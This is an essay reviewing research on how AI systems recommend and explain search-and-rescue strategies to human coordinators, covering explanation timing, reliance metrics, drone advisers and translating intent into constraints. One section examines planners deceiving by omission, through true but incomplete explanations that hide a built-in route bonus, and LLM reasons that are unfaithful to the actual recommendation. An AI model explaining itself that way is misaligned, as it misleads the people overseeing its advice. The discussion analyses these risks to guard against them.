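In the first study, 22 people took the robot's role and explained twelve plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. When asked only to show that each plan was correct and optimal, they mostly marked every difference. When also asked to give as little information as possible, most produced the shortest complete explanation. People seem to explain plans in roughly this way, at least when the task is to annotate a map. The participants were less convinced that the corrections were sufficient, though, and many added written notes. Some compared the cost of the plan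 with the alternatives.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a plan and said whether it was optimal or merely workable. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and requesting an explanation lost 5. Players who requested an explanation answered correctly in the great majority of cases. But the complete explanations always came with optimal plans, so a player who treated any explanation as a sign of a good plan would also have scored well. Some players saw explanations that covered only the recommended route. On a few maps, these could not prove that the plan was optimal. These players also did well, which is better evidence that people were following the content of the explanations.

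In the study, the plans that players expected had an average cost of 16 and needed no corrections, while the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. These averages come from different mixes of maps, so they can be compared only roughly.

Players asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the difficulty of working out the best route. A coordinator may therefore want an explanation even when she and the system have the same facts, because she has not had time to work through them.

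### Explaining when the user is surprised

An explanation with every message soon becomes a nuisance. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, tried to work out when a system should offer one. In their game, a player digs for treasure in a maze while drones with unreliable sensors keep updating the route they recommend. The system assumes that the player still expects the last route it gave her. When the recommendation changes, it calculates two quantities:

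- D, the difference between the rewards that the old and new routes promise
- T, the difference between the places they pass through, with nearby places counting for more

It sets the value of an explanation at the largest of αD, βT and γD + κT, where the Greek letters are weights that the designers adjust for the task. It gives the explanation only if this value exceeds the penalty for interrupting. A searcher would probably get an explanation for suddenly having to turn round, but not for a slight change to the route an hour ahead.

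Ten graduate students in robotics and human–computer interaction watched recordings of the game and rated how useful an explanation would be at various moments, from 1 to 5. Their average rating was 2.34 when the system explained itself on every turn, 2.74 when it did so on every fourth turn, and 4.16 when it used the formula. The last two schedules each had five explanations in 21 turns, so the formula's advantage came from better timing. However, the students only watched, and someone might have less patience during a search.

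Luebbers and colleagues then asked what the explanations should contain. They had 91 people play the game online and used the formula to determine when to explain. Some players saw outcome-based reasons, such as how many treasures they could expect to find by each route. Others saw map-based reasons, which showed how the drones' estimates of where the treasures were had changed. A third group saw no reasons.

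| | Outcome-based | Map-based | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Seconds per move | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Trust in the system, 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Interpretability of the reasons, 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 5.2 | – |

Players given outcome-based reasons followed the advice significantly more often and found significantly more treasure than either of the other groups. But they rated their reasons as less interpretable than players given map-based reasons rated theirs, and they trusted the system less.

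Outcome-based reasons explain what the advice will lead to, while map-based reasons explain why the system gave it. A coordinator deciding on a strategy would need both. Several questionnaire statements, such as "I understood how the system arrives at its answer", concerned only the system's reasoning, which may be partly why the map-based reasons scored higher.

The results still count against the view that understanding matters most. Map-based reasons, which players felt they understood better, did not significantly increase compliance or treasure compared with no reasons. This may be because the drones gave good advice, so players did well simply by following it (the correlation between compliance and treasure was 0.77). Luebbers and colleagues expect outcome-based reasons to do harm when the advice is poor, because such reasons give players little to question.

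### Arrows and heatmaps

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, reported in *Descriptive and Prescriptive Visual Guidance to Improve Shared Situational Awareness* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2022), distinguished prescriptive guidance, which shows people what to do, from descriptive guidance, which shows them the state of the world and leaves the decision to them.

Nineteen people wore augmented-reality headsets and searched a grid of 45 virtual boxes for four mines. A drone searched too, with a sensor that gave a false alarm on 10% of empty boxes and missed 1% of mines. In one round, arrows on the floor showed players where to go next. In another, a heatmap coloured each box by its chance of holding a mine. In the last round, players had both.

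Players finished fastest with the two displays together, in 237 seconds on average, compared with 253 for the arrows alone and 297 for the heatmap alone. Only the difference between the combined version and the heatmap was significant. Players always used the combined version last, because they had to learn its two parts first, so some of its advantage may have come from practice.

Players found the arrows easy to follow until the direction changed. The drone sometimes updated its estimates and sent a player back the way she had come, and one participant complained that "you couldn't see why the system was changing its mind". Comparing the three displays at the end, players ranked both versions with a heatmap above the arrows alone for trust and for help with decisions. Eleven of the 19 would have chosen the combined version for another round.

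With arrows alone, players who followed the advice less tended to need more moves to finish (r = −0.49 between compliance and moves). With both displays, compliance and moves were almost unrelated (r = −0.11). Tabrez and colleagues suggest that the heatmap helped people depart from the route when that made sense. This is plausible, but with so few players the two correlations could easily differ by chance.

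A list of goals and constraints is unlike either display. A map showing the planned routes over the system's estimate of the hiker's position would combine the two displays.

### Showing a whole strategy in advance

Arrows and route explanations concern the next few steps, while a strategy covers the whole task. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, propose showing users how a system would behave in a few well-chosen situations before they decide to rely on it. They contrast this with explaining a single decision. An explanation might give the reasons a medical system prescribed a drug to one patient, whereas a strategy summary would describe several patients in different conditions and the treatment each would get.

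For the lost hiker, a summary might show what the searchers would do if a drone failed, if fog covered the ridge at three o'clock, or if somebody found a glove near the summit. Amir and colleagues say the system has to select the situations, describe them in terms the user recognises, and present them through an interface that lets both the user and the system guide the exploration. They think a good summary should cover the situations users care about, take little time to read, suit the user's purpose and indicate how likely each situation is.

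Their paper is a proposal with no experiment, although they suggest search-and-rescue robots as a test. Users may generalise too far from the examples. A coordinator who sees sensible behaviour in three situations may expect it in a fourth, where the system would call off the search too early.

Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested a similar idea with strategies that a person and a robot carry out together. In one of their two games, a maze, each player has to collect a treasure behind a door that opens only while the other player stands on a button. The players can do this in several orders, but it goes badly if they have different orders in mind.

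The researchers grouped recordings of earlier games by strategy. For each group, they looked for landmarks, which are moments that every game in the group passes through. Some participants received an explanation made of pictures of these landmarks with short captions, which ChatGPT wrote from descriptions of successive landmarks. Others received a video that paused at the landmarks, an ordinary video, or no explanation. The researchers recruited 49 people and analysed data from 43, with 7 to 14 in each condition.

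In the maze, people who saw landmarks, either in pictures or in the paused video, finished their first game significantly faster than people who got no explanation. The ordinary video brought no significant improvement. People also followed the robot's suggested strategy more often after seeing landmark pictures than after seeing the ordinary video. The other game was simpler because players only had to reach their goals without colliding. In that game, all three kinds of explanation shortened players' first game, and none led people to follow the suggestion more often than the others did.

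The faster first games are unsurprising, because people without an explanation had to guess what their partner intended. As a harder test, participants ended by playing two games with a new robot that followed a random strategy and did not reveal it. Earlier explanations made no significant difference in either game. Pandya and colleagues suspect that everyone had learned the maze by then, after playing it four times. Explaining a strategy therefore seems to help people carry it out, but the experiment provides no evidence that doing so helps them work with a partner who follows a different one.

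### Strategies written as readable rules

A system could use a strategy that people can read instead of explaining an opaque one. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a policy tree, a branching set of if-then rules that determines what an AI teammate does. The paper tests this approach in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players share a kitchen and earn points by delivering soups.

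A large language model writes two trees, one that predicts what the partner will do next and one that uses the prediction to choose the AI player's action. For example, if a soup is ready and the partner seems likely to deliver it, the AI player can start preparing onions for the next one. The language model turns the trees into computer code, which the AI player uses in a practice game. The language model then reads a record of the game, identifies a branch that caused a problem and rewrites it. The new version replaces the old one if it scores at least as well. After several rounds, the AI player can use the finished tree without running the language model again.

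The method earned 35% more reward than the average of eight other methods when the partners were unfamiliar AI players. That average includes some weak methods, and the advantage over the strongest of the eight was about 6% across all the kitchens and roles. The trees also needed 78% fewer queries than two methods that consult a language model during play, and cut the delay before each decision by 97%.

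Zhang and colleagues chose trees because people can easily inspect and revise them. In trials with human partners, they compared the reward earned by three versions of the method, and the full version had the highest average in all five kitchens. This is evidence that the trees work well with human partners, but a player can score well without reading her partner's rules. Readable rules may also be less helpful to a coordinator than to a programmer. The coordinator could check what the system would do in any situation, but she would have to work out from dozens of branches that it was putting the valley first.

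### Whether the explanation is the real reason

The reason a system gives for a strategy can be clear and convincing yet have little to do with how the system reached its recommendation. A user who understands that reason still doesn't know why the system recommended the strategy, so her approval is a weak check on it.

Planning researchers have a good reply to this objection. In model reconciliation, every correction to the user's model must agree with the planner's model, and the recommended plan must be the best one under the corrected model. Anyone with access to both models can check these requirements. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without the first requirement, a planner could deceive people by giving explanations that were false according to its own model.

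However, the reply covers less than it seems to. The planner's model may be wrong, as when the phone record is out of date. A short explanation can also mislead by leaving things out. Suppose the footbridge and the gully are blocked, but the quarry track is open and the cut-through has shortened it to 60 minutes. The drone manufacturer has built in a 12-minute bonus for any route where the drones can recharge, and only the forest road qualifies. The planner therefore counts the 70-minute forest road as 58 minutes and recommends it.

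The coordinator doesn't know about the bonus or the cut-through. The shortest complete explanation is still that the bridge and the gully are blocked, because the other routes on her map take 70 and 90 minutes. Both statements are true, but they lead her to accept a route that is ten minutes slower than the best one. A monotonic explanation would have to include the bonus, since otherwise the forest road would stop looking best once she heard about the cut-through. When the system's goals may differ from the user's, the longer explanation is worth the extra time.

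When a language model writes both a strategy and the reason for it, the reason is harder to check, because there is usually no separate list of facts and costs from which somebody could recompute the strategy. The model generates the reason as it does the rest of its text, and the reason may be plausible even if it isn't what led to the recommendation. Having the model write out its reasoning first helps only if the recommendation depends on that reasoning.

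Developers can partly test for this. Suppose a language model recommends the valley and cites the phone record. Developers could ask it several times with the record and several times without it, because the answers may vary. If the model recommends the valley just as often without the record, the record probably made little difference. If it switches to the ridge, the record mattered, although perhaps not in the way the model described. A coordinator has no time to run these tests during a search, so developers would have to run them beforehand on similar cases.

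The policy tree of Zhang and colleagues avoids part of the problem because the AI player acts on the same rules that people can read, although it may be unclear why the language model proposed them. Alternatively, a language model could translate the coordinator's words into goals and constraints, and a planner could choose the plan. The coordinator could then check the translation by reading it, and the explanation of the plan would come from the model the planner used to produce it.

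## The view that a strategy should be judged by what the team achieves

On the third view, a strategy is good to recommend if the coordinator and the system achieve more with it than she would have achieved with her own plan. Her acceptance and understanding matter only to the extent that they help bring this about. A hiker with a broken leg, for example, gains nothing from her liking or understanding a strategy unless the strategy brings searchers to him sooner.

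In rescue, much of the case for this view rests on the need for speed. *Avalanche Survival Rates in Switzerland, 1981-2020* recounts an analysis of Swiss accidents between 1981 and 1991, in which people buried by an avalanche had a 92% chance of surviving the first 15 minutes but only a 30% chance at 35 minutes. A lost hiker usually has longer, but *An agent-based model reveals lost person behavior* notes that time affects survival in wilderness searches too, and that the pressure to cover large areas quickly puts searchers at risk. If the coordinator spends twenty minutes adjusting a strategy to her taste or reading an explanation of it, the hiker suffers most from the delay.

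Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply the same reasoning to explanations, judging them by how much they improve people's decisions rather than by how clear people find them. They cite a large meta-analysis in which explanations brought no significant improvement. By this standard, Luebbers and colleagues' outcome-based reasons were better than their map-based ones, because players found more treasure with the outcome-based reasons.

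Judging a strategy by what the team achieves includes considering whether people will accept it. Suppose one strategy would raise the chance of finding the hiker today by 10 percentage points over the coordinator's own plan, but she would accept it only half the time. Another would raise the chance by 7 points, and she would accept it 90% of the time. Recommending the first would raise the chance by 5 points on average, and recommending the second would raise it by 6.3, so the system should recommend the second.

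This kind of compromise is not always worthwhile. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) considers someone who follows the whole recommended policy with probability θ and otherwise follows her own. Her expected result is θR(recommended) + (1 − θ)R(own), where R is the expected result of a policy. If θ is the same for every recommendation, the best policy is also the best one to recommend. When she accepts or rejects a policy as a whole, a compromise therefore helps only if it makes her more likely to accept.

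### Relying on the right recommendations

Appropriate reliance avoids both over-reliance, or accepting recommendations that are worse than one's own choice, and under-reliance, or rejecting better ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 studies that measured reliance this way and distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude. A coordinator might distrust a system but follow it because she has no time to think of an alternative, or she might trust it simply because it agrees with her.

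Much of this research uses questions with a right answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) compares people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice. Switching from a right answer to wrong advice is over-reliance, while switching from a wrong answer to right advice is appropriate. Researchers often record only how frequently people switch, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this shows how much people rely on the advice, not whether they should.

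Search strategies are seldom right or wrong in this way, and the result of a search can be a poor guide to how good the choice of strategy was. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two identical loan applications. The AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the advice is appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the person can expect the AI to do better than she would. On this definition, the coordinator may be right to accept a strategy that sends everyone to the valley even if the hiker turns out to be on the ridge.

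They also show that good reliance does not guarantee good results. For example, two people, Avery and Blake, could sort images into a thousand categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Both follow the AI exactly when it is right, yet Avery reaches 82% accuracy and Blake 55%. Fok and Weld conclude that researchers should look mainly at the team's overall performance.

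### Counting gains instead of acceptances

A simple formula shows how acceptance affects results. Let q be the chance that a recommended strategy is better than the user's own choice. Let a be the probability that she accepts it when it is better, and b the probability that she accepts it when it is worse. G is the average gain from accepting a better strategy, and L the average loss from accepting a worse one. If she rejects the recommendation, she keeps her own choice and neither gains nor loses. Then:

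expected gain = q·a·G − (1 − q)·b·L

Suppose three coordinators use the same system, with q = 0.7 and G = L = 10. One point is worth a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of finding the hiker today. All the numbers are invented.

| Coordinator | Accepts better strategies (a) | Accepts worse strategies (b) | Accepts overall | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 80% | 60% | 74% | 3.8 |
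| Ben | 95% | 95% | 95% | 3.8 |
| Carla | 80% | 20% | 62% | 5.0 |

Ben accepts far more recommendations than Asha but gains no more from them. He earns 6.65 points from better strategies, compared with her 5.6, but loses 2.85 points on worse ones, compared with her 1.8. Carla accepts the fewest and gains the most, because she rejects four-fifths of the worse strategies. If success were measured by acceptance rate, the system would seem to work best for Ben and worst for Carla.

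A system that proposed only what the coordinator was already about to do could have a perfect acceptance rate and zero gain. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, count reliance only when the person and the AI would have chosen differently.

Their framework also separates two reasons why people fall short. In the example, a coordinator who accepted every strategy would gain 7 − 3 = 4.0 points, more than Asha or Ben gains. A coordinator who could always tell better strategies from worse ones would accept only the better ones, 70% of the total, and gain 7.0 points. Asha and Ben each fall 3.2 points short of this, but for different reasons.

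Asha accepts 74% of the recommendations, which is close to the ideal rate. If she accepted the best 74%, she would gain 6.6 points. So 0.4 points of her shortfall come from how often she accepts, and 2.8 come from accepting the wrong ones. If Ben accepted the best 95%, he would gain only 4.5 points, so he loses 2.5 points by accepting too often and 0.7 by accepting the wrong ones.

Ben might improve if he knew how often the system was wrong. Asha probably needs more help with individual cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues similarly suggest telling people how accurate the AI is if they misjudge it, and trying better displays or prompts to think if they know its accuracy but still choose badly.

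Asha and Ben tie only because gains and losses are the same size. Suppose accepting a worse strategy loses 40 points, perhaps because it also puts searchers in danger. Asha's expected gain falls to −1.6 and Ben's to −4.75, so both would do better without the system, while Carla still gains 3.2. Somebody has to decide how many points a searcher's injury is worth, so judging strategies by results still requires asking people what they want, at least when setting the scoring.

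*Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration* (Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues, 2017) also reports an experiment in which people did better with the advice they followed less often. Computer science students ran a simulated warehouse with ten robots while a program advised them on what to do next. One version of the program looked one action ahead, and another looked two ahead. Students followed 91.6% of the one-step advice and 80.6% of the two-step advice, but they packed more orders with the two-step version (25 out of 26, compared with 23.8). Both differences were statistically significant.

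This doesn't show that the students were right to reject advice. The two-step advice may have helped more when they followed it, and they might have packed more orders by following all of it. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspected that people had not understood the reasons for advice that looked further ahead. However, students they tested from other subjects followed more than 98% of both two-step and three-step advice, and packed more orders with the three-step advice (21.2 compared with 18.4).

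### An adviser for drone operators

The same researchers tested an adviser for people searching with ground robots. Operators followed more than 95% of its advice and found more objects, for example 37.7 instead of 31.2 in a simulated office building. The researchers had estimated the robots' performance by simulating robots that never broke down or needed a human. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) considered this too unrealistic for drones, which often need help, so in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* they trained their adviser on searches by real operators.

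In their task, one person supervises six simulated drones that have 20 minutes to search part of a town for 18 to 20 targets. Image-recognition software alerts the operator when it may have spotted someone, and she confirms or dismisses the sighting. She also deals with stuck drones, reads intelligence messages and can change how the drones search, for instance by making them fly higher or by raising the confidence the software needs before it alerts her. If she sets this threshold too low, she gets many false alarms, and if she sets it too high, the drones may fly past someone who needs help.

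Recording people's searches is expensive, so Barr and colleagues made variations on a small number of recordings. For each recording, they measured how long the operator spent on each kind of action and how accurately she judged sightings. They then ran the search again in the simulator with an artificial operator that had the same speed, accuracy and opening settings. The artificial operator changed the settings at about the same times as the real one, but sometimes made an extra change at random, so that the researchers could see what happened next. This produced about 1,000 artificial searches.

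To check that these searches were realistic, the researchers made six variations on each of ten other recordings. A program that groups similar searches then put 58 of the 60 variations with their original recordings.

The researchers next trained a model to predict how well the rest of a search would go from its current state. Operators find targets too rarely for the number found to be a good training signal, so the researchers developed a broader score, for which they also considered measures such as the area scanned and how long alerts went unanswered. The model's predictions were off by 0.55 on average, on a scale from 1 to 22.

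During a search, the adviser lists actions the operator could take, such as answering an alert or raising a threshold by various amounts. It predicts the state each action would lead to, allowing for the time the action would take her, and uses the model to estimate that state's value. It can also combine promising small changes into a larger one, such as new thresholds for every type of area. It then shows her the three best actions, leaving out any with a negative estimated value. She can ignore this list, which changes every few seconds and whenever a new alert comes in.

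Before testing the adviser on people, Barr and colleagues checked its advice on the alert thresholds. They simulated what would have happened in eight operators' searches if the operator had raised the thresholds, lowered them or left them alone. Raising them was best for five operators and leaving them alone for the other three. The adviser never recommended lowering them. But for the first five operators, it recommended raising them in only 11% of states and otherwise told the operators to deal with an alert. The researchers think this caution helped to win acceptance. Caution probably raises q in the formula, but the team also misses changes that would have helped.

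Barr and colleagues recruited 40 people in two batches, mostly technology workers and computer science students. The first batch searched without the adviser and provided the training data. People in the second batch each completed four searches, two with the adviser and two without, and half of them used the adviser first. They earned 15 cents for each target in addition to a fixed payment.

With the adviser, operators found 20% more targets (p = 0.04) and scanned 26.2% more of the search area (p = 0.002), with no significant change in workload. Both tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an improvement. The usual two-sided test would double the p-value for targets to about 0.08, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The evidence that the adviser helped operators scan more of the search area is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped them find more targets.

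The experiment compared the adviser only with searching without one, so it does not show how much the elaborate training contributed. A simple reminder to free stuck drones first might have provided some of the benefit, since operators who left them waiting typically found fewer targets.

Barr and colleagues report that operators followed the advice "in most instances" but give no overall rate. Operators changed the search settings or the difficulty ratings of areas 2.25 times per search without the adviser and 6.75 times with it. Of those 6.75 changes, 4.25 came from the advice and 2.5 were the operators' own. Operators made about as many changes on their own initiative as they did without the adviser, so the advice seems to have added to their own decisions rather than replaced them.

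The results do not give separate values for a and b, so the operators may have done well because nearly all the advice was good or because they were good at spotting bad advice. The second explanation is possible because they could interpret maps and intelligence messages that the adviser could not. The adviser also recommended actions rather than strategies. A new threshold for every type of area affects the rest of the search, but it gives operators much less to judge than a full set of goals and constraints would.

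### Choosing before the outcome is known

The main objection to this view is that a coordinator cannot use it when she has to make a decision, because she cannot tell which strategy will achieve more. Researchers who run a simulation know where they put the targets and can repeat the search with a different strategy. The coordinator has one search, and even afterwards she will not know how a different strategy would have turned out.

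If she knows from the system's record that q = 0.7, and knows that gains and losses are equal, she could accept everything and expect to gain 4.0 points per recommendation, but then there is little reason to ask her. More generally, if she cannot tell better strategies from worse, a equals b, and the formula becomes a × [qG − (1 − q)L]. She then does best by accepting every recommendation if the part in brackets is positive and rejecting every one if it is negative. To do better than either rule, she needs information that distinguishes good recommendations from bad ones.

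The phone record could provide it. Suppose the record is several hours old for 60% of the recommended strategies that are worse than her own, but for only 10% of those that are better. Then, out of 100 recommendations, 18 of the 30 worse ones and 7 of the 70 better ones depend on an old record. If she rejects these 25 and accepts the rest, a is 0.9 and b is 0.4, and her expected gain rises from 4.0 to 5.1. She can do this only if she knows that the strategy depends on the phone record and how old the record is.

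So someone who cares only about results still has a reason to want the coordinator to understand the strategy, but this reason applies only to information that should change her decision. If 30% of the better strategies were also based on old records, 21 better strategies and 18 worse ones would be based on them. She should then accept the recommendation even if it is based on an old record, so learning the record's age would not have helped her.

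Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the advice. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can follow the path and check. If the AI instead says which of three exits is closest, they predict that showing only the path to that exit would not help much, because people would still have to work out the paths to the other two, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would help.

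Choosing a search strategy is more like choosing between the exits, because the coordinator has to compare it with the alternatives. It is also harder, because nobody knows where the hiker is. She can still check parts of the strategy, such as whether the footbridge is standing or the phone record is recent, and a failed check may give her good reason to reject it. But even if every check succeeds, she does not know that the strategy is better than her own plan.

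One answer to the objection is that designers should judge strategies by results so that coordinators don't have to. They could run many simulated searches, measure a and b, and keep whatever helps people tell good recommendations from bad. This is a sensible way to develop a system, but it requires knowing what each person would have chosen without the recommendation. The obvious way to find out is to have people write their own strategy first, which is the work that strategy recommendation is supposed to save them. Volunteers in a simulation could do this, but it would take too long in a real search.

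## The view that people should help to make the strategy

The fourth view is that strategy recommendation, though meant to spare people the work of writing strategies, should leave them some of it. A coordinator who helps to make a strategy has to think about the search, and she can contribute what she knows before the system finalizes its proposal.

When the system hands her a finished strategy, she only has to decide whether a list of goals looks sensible, which is easier than her original question of where the hiker might have gone. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this arrangement "recommend and defend", because the system gives an answer, justifies it, and leaves the user to react.

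Seeing an answer first also affects the answers people come up with. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how students had ranked in a maths test. Their forecasts differed from a statistical model's by 8 percentiles on average if they saw the model's forecast first, and by 19 if they didn't see it. The influence helped in this experiment because the model was usually more accurate than the participants, but it would be harmful if the coordinator had been about to think of something better.

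She may well know things that the system doesn't. Suppose the hiker's brother has mentioned that the hiker photographs eagles, and she knows that a pair nests on the ridge. An explanation of the recommended strategy would not lead her to connect these facts, because the strategy follows from the phone record. She is more likely to connect them while working out for herself where to search.

*Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an AI agent whose plans users can edit, lists this kind of prior knowledge among the likely benefits of planning together. It also suggests that planning together can clear up vague requests, that some users plan better than the agent in their own field, and that people can watch an agent less closely once they have agreed on a plan. These are hypotheses about why the extra effort at the start might be worthwhile.

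A coordinator could take part by describing her strategy in ordinary language, by editing a draft, or by weighing evidence about the options before anyone proposes a strategy.

### From a paragraph to goals and constraints

Army and search-and-rescue commanders often give their teams a "commander's intent", a statement of what the team has to achieve and what would count as success. The team can then work out the details. Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2022), in *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, tried to give AI systems the same kind of instruction by translating a written strategy into goals and constraints.

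The examples came from 230 people, who used a version of Risk with 21 territories. Each person learned the rules, took a quiz, and then saw a map on which two opponents had already placed their troops. The person placed 14 troops, rated six goals from −100 to 100, and chose up to eight constraints. For the goal "maximize battles", a rating of 100 meant fighting as much as possible and −100 as little as possible. Finally, the person described the strategy in at least 200 characters. Most people did this for several maps, spending about ten minutes on each. This produced 1,053 examples, whose descriptions averaged 99 words.

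The researchers used these examples to train a program that predicts the goals and constraints from the description and the troop placements. The program is built on RoBERTa, a fairly small language model that turns text into lists of numbers and does not write replies. The researchers added a marker to the text for each goal, such as "maximize battles". RoBERTa produces a list of numbers for each marker, and a small classifier converts each list into a prediction. Because each goal has its own marker, the program can learn to use different words to predict different goals. A second copy of RoBERTa handles the constraints in the same way, with eight markers.

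For the goals, the researchers divided the scale into five bands of 40 points, and the program has to choose the right band. Training reduces a measure of error called a loss, which here has two parts:

loss = α × cross-entropy + (1 − α) × squared error

Cross-entropy is high when the program gives the correct band a low probability. It doesn't measure how far off a guess is, so the researchers added the squared error. If a player rated battles at 90, guessing the second-highest band then gives a smaller loss than guessing the lowest. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

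The constraints have a different problem. Each of the eight classifiers chooses from 190 options, including leaving its place empty, but the order in which a player happened to list her constraints means nothing. Suppose a search coordinator listed "nobody on the ridge after dark" and then "a radio for every party". The program produces these probabilities:

| | Darkness rule | Radio rule |
|---|---|---|
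| First classifier | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Second classifier | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The program has clearly found both rules, but an ordinary loss scores the first classifier against the darkness rule and the second against the radio rule, which gives −ln 0.05 − ln 0.10 = 5.3. The researchers therefore used order-agnostic cross-entropy, which scores the predictions against whichever order fits them best and gives −ln 0.90 − ln 0.80 = 0.3. Eight constraints can come in 40,320 orders, so the program uses a standard matching method to find the best one without trying them all. Training starts with the ordinary loss and gradually switches to the order-agnostic one.

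The researchers also generated 4,000 artificial strategies, wrote descriptions of them from templates, and trained the program on these before the real ones. With all the additions, accuracy on constraints rose from 63% for plain RoBERTa to 68%, but accuracy on goals rose only from 44% to 46%.

### How well the translation worked

For the version they published in 2023, Tambwekar and colleagues compared the program with 114 people and with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. All worked from the same 30 descriptions, which were not in the program's training data. The people and ChatGPT received the same instructions and one worked example.

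| | Goals correct, out of 6 | Constraints correct, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained program | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The program did significantly better than both on goals and on constraints. The ChatGPT result is out of date, because language models have improved enormously since GPT-3.5, but the result for people is more lasting. Guessing at random among five bands would get 1.2 goals right on average, so people who read a hundred words about someone else's strategy were only slightly better than chance at judging how much the writer cared about each goal.

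The researchers think this is partly because people use the scale differently, so that one player's 50 is another's 90. If so, a better language model could not fully solve the problem, because "I'd like to fight a fair amount" does not contain the number. The constraint scores are probably also inflated, since they appear to give credit for places the program correctly left empty.

Getting 46% of goals right is not enough for a coordinator to hand over a paragraph without checking the result. If errors on different goals were independent, all six would be right only about 1% of the time. Many of the errors may be small, and a goal that is one band off might not change the plan, but the coordinator would have to see the plan to know.

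The experiment was also easier than real use because participants wrote their descriptions after filling in the goals and constraints, and by then they had probably picked up the vocabulary the program needed. Tambwekar and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they only assumed that people find ordinary language easier than a structured form. They also did not have an AI player use the translated strategies, so nobody knows whether it would have played as the participants intended.

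Mistranslating an instruction is dangerous because the planner can then work perfectly and still produce the wrong plan. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that formal guarantees may fail when a system misinterprets language. If the coordinator says "keep people off the ridge tonight" and the system records a rule against searching the ridge at all, the planner will reliably apply the wrong rule and keep the drones in the valley too. The system should therefore show her the translated constraints and the resulting plan before anyone sets off.

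### Changing a plan by describing the change

More recent evidence comes from a related task, in which a language model revises a plan according to written feedback. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) started with 200 correct plans for answering questions. From these they made 1,150 damaged plans, for example by removing a step or assigning one to the wrong AI agent, and wrote an instruction for undoing each change. For plans that solved maths problems, they could run the repaired plan and check the answer.

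| Repair | Model rewrites the whole plan | Model lists edits for a program to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86% | 27% |
| Correct a step's description | 86% | 91% |
| Change the agent for a step | 86% | 86% |
| Merge two steps in sequence | 86% | 37% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 17% |

The percentages show how often the repaired plan reached the right answer. Listing edits worked well for a change to one step, but larger repairs need several edits that depend on each other, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. Rewriting the whole plan was more reliable, although it sometimes changed steps that should have stayed the same (up to about 3%, depending on the repair). A coordinator who asks for more searching on the ridge would not want to lose the rule about radios, so the system should highlight everything that changed.

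These instructions were also unusually clear. They named the step and described the exact repair, whereas a coordinator might just say that the plan seems a bit thin on the ridge. Steps in a plan are also easier to specify than the weights of goals. The results suggest that current models can usually carry out a precise request, but don't show how well they would infer a whole strategy from a loose description.

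### People accept what they can change

Editing a draft takes the coordinator less effort than describing a strategy from scratch, and there is good evidence that editing makes people more willing to use a system's advice. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, 288 people forecast the test ranks of 20 real students from nine facts about each, and earned more for accuracy. All of them learned that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most then had to choose between the model and their own judgment.

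Only 32% of people chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts. Because the researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, the difference is good evidence that being able to modify the advice made people more likely to accept it.

The amount of control hardly mattered, as long as people had some. In a second study with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. That rose to 71% when they could move the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. People did not use all the freedom they had, and those with a limit of 2 moved the forecasts by 1.3 percentiles on average.

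People who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts overall, but this was because more of them used the model. Their adjustments often made its forecasts worse. A third study let people choose a method for a second round of forecasts after they had seen how they did in the first. These were the average errors in the second round:

| Method | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
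| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |

The people who chose each method may have differed in other ways. However, the researchers randomly gave people the option of either limited or free adjustment, and those with the limited option did better.

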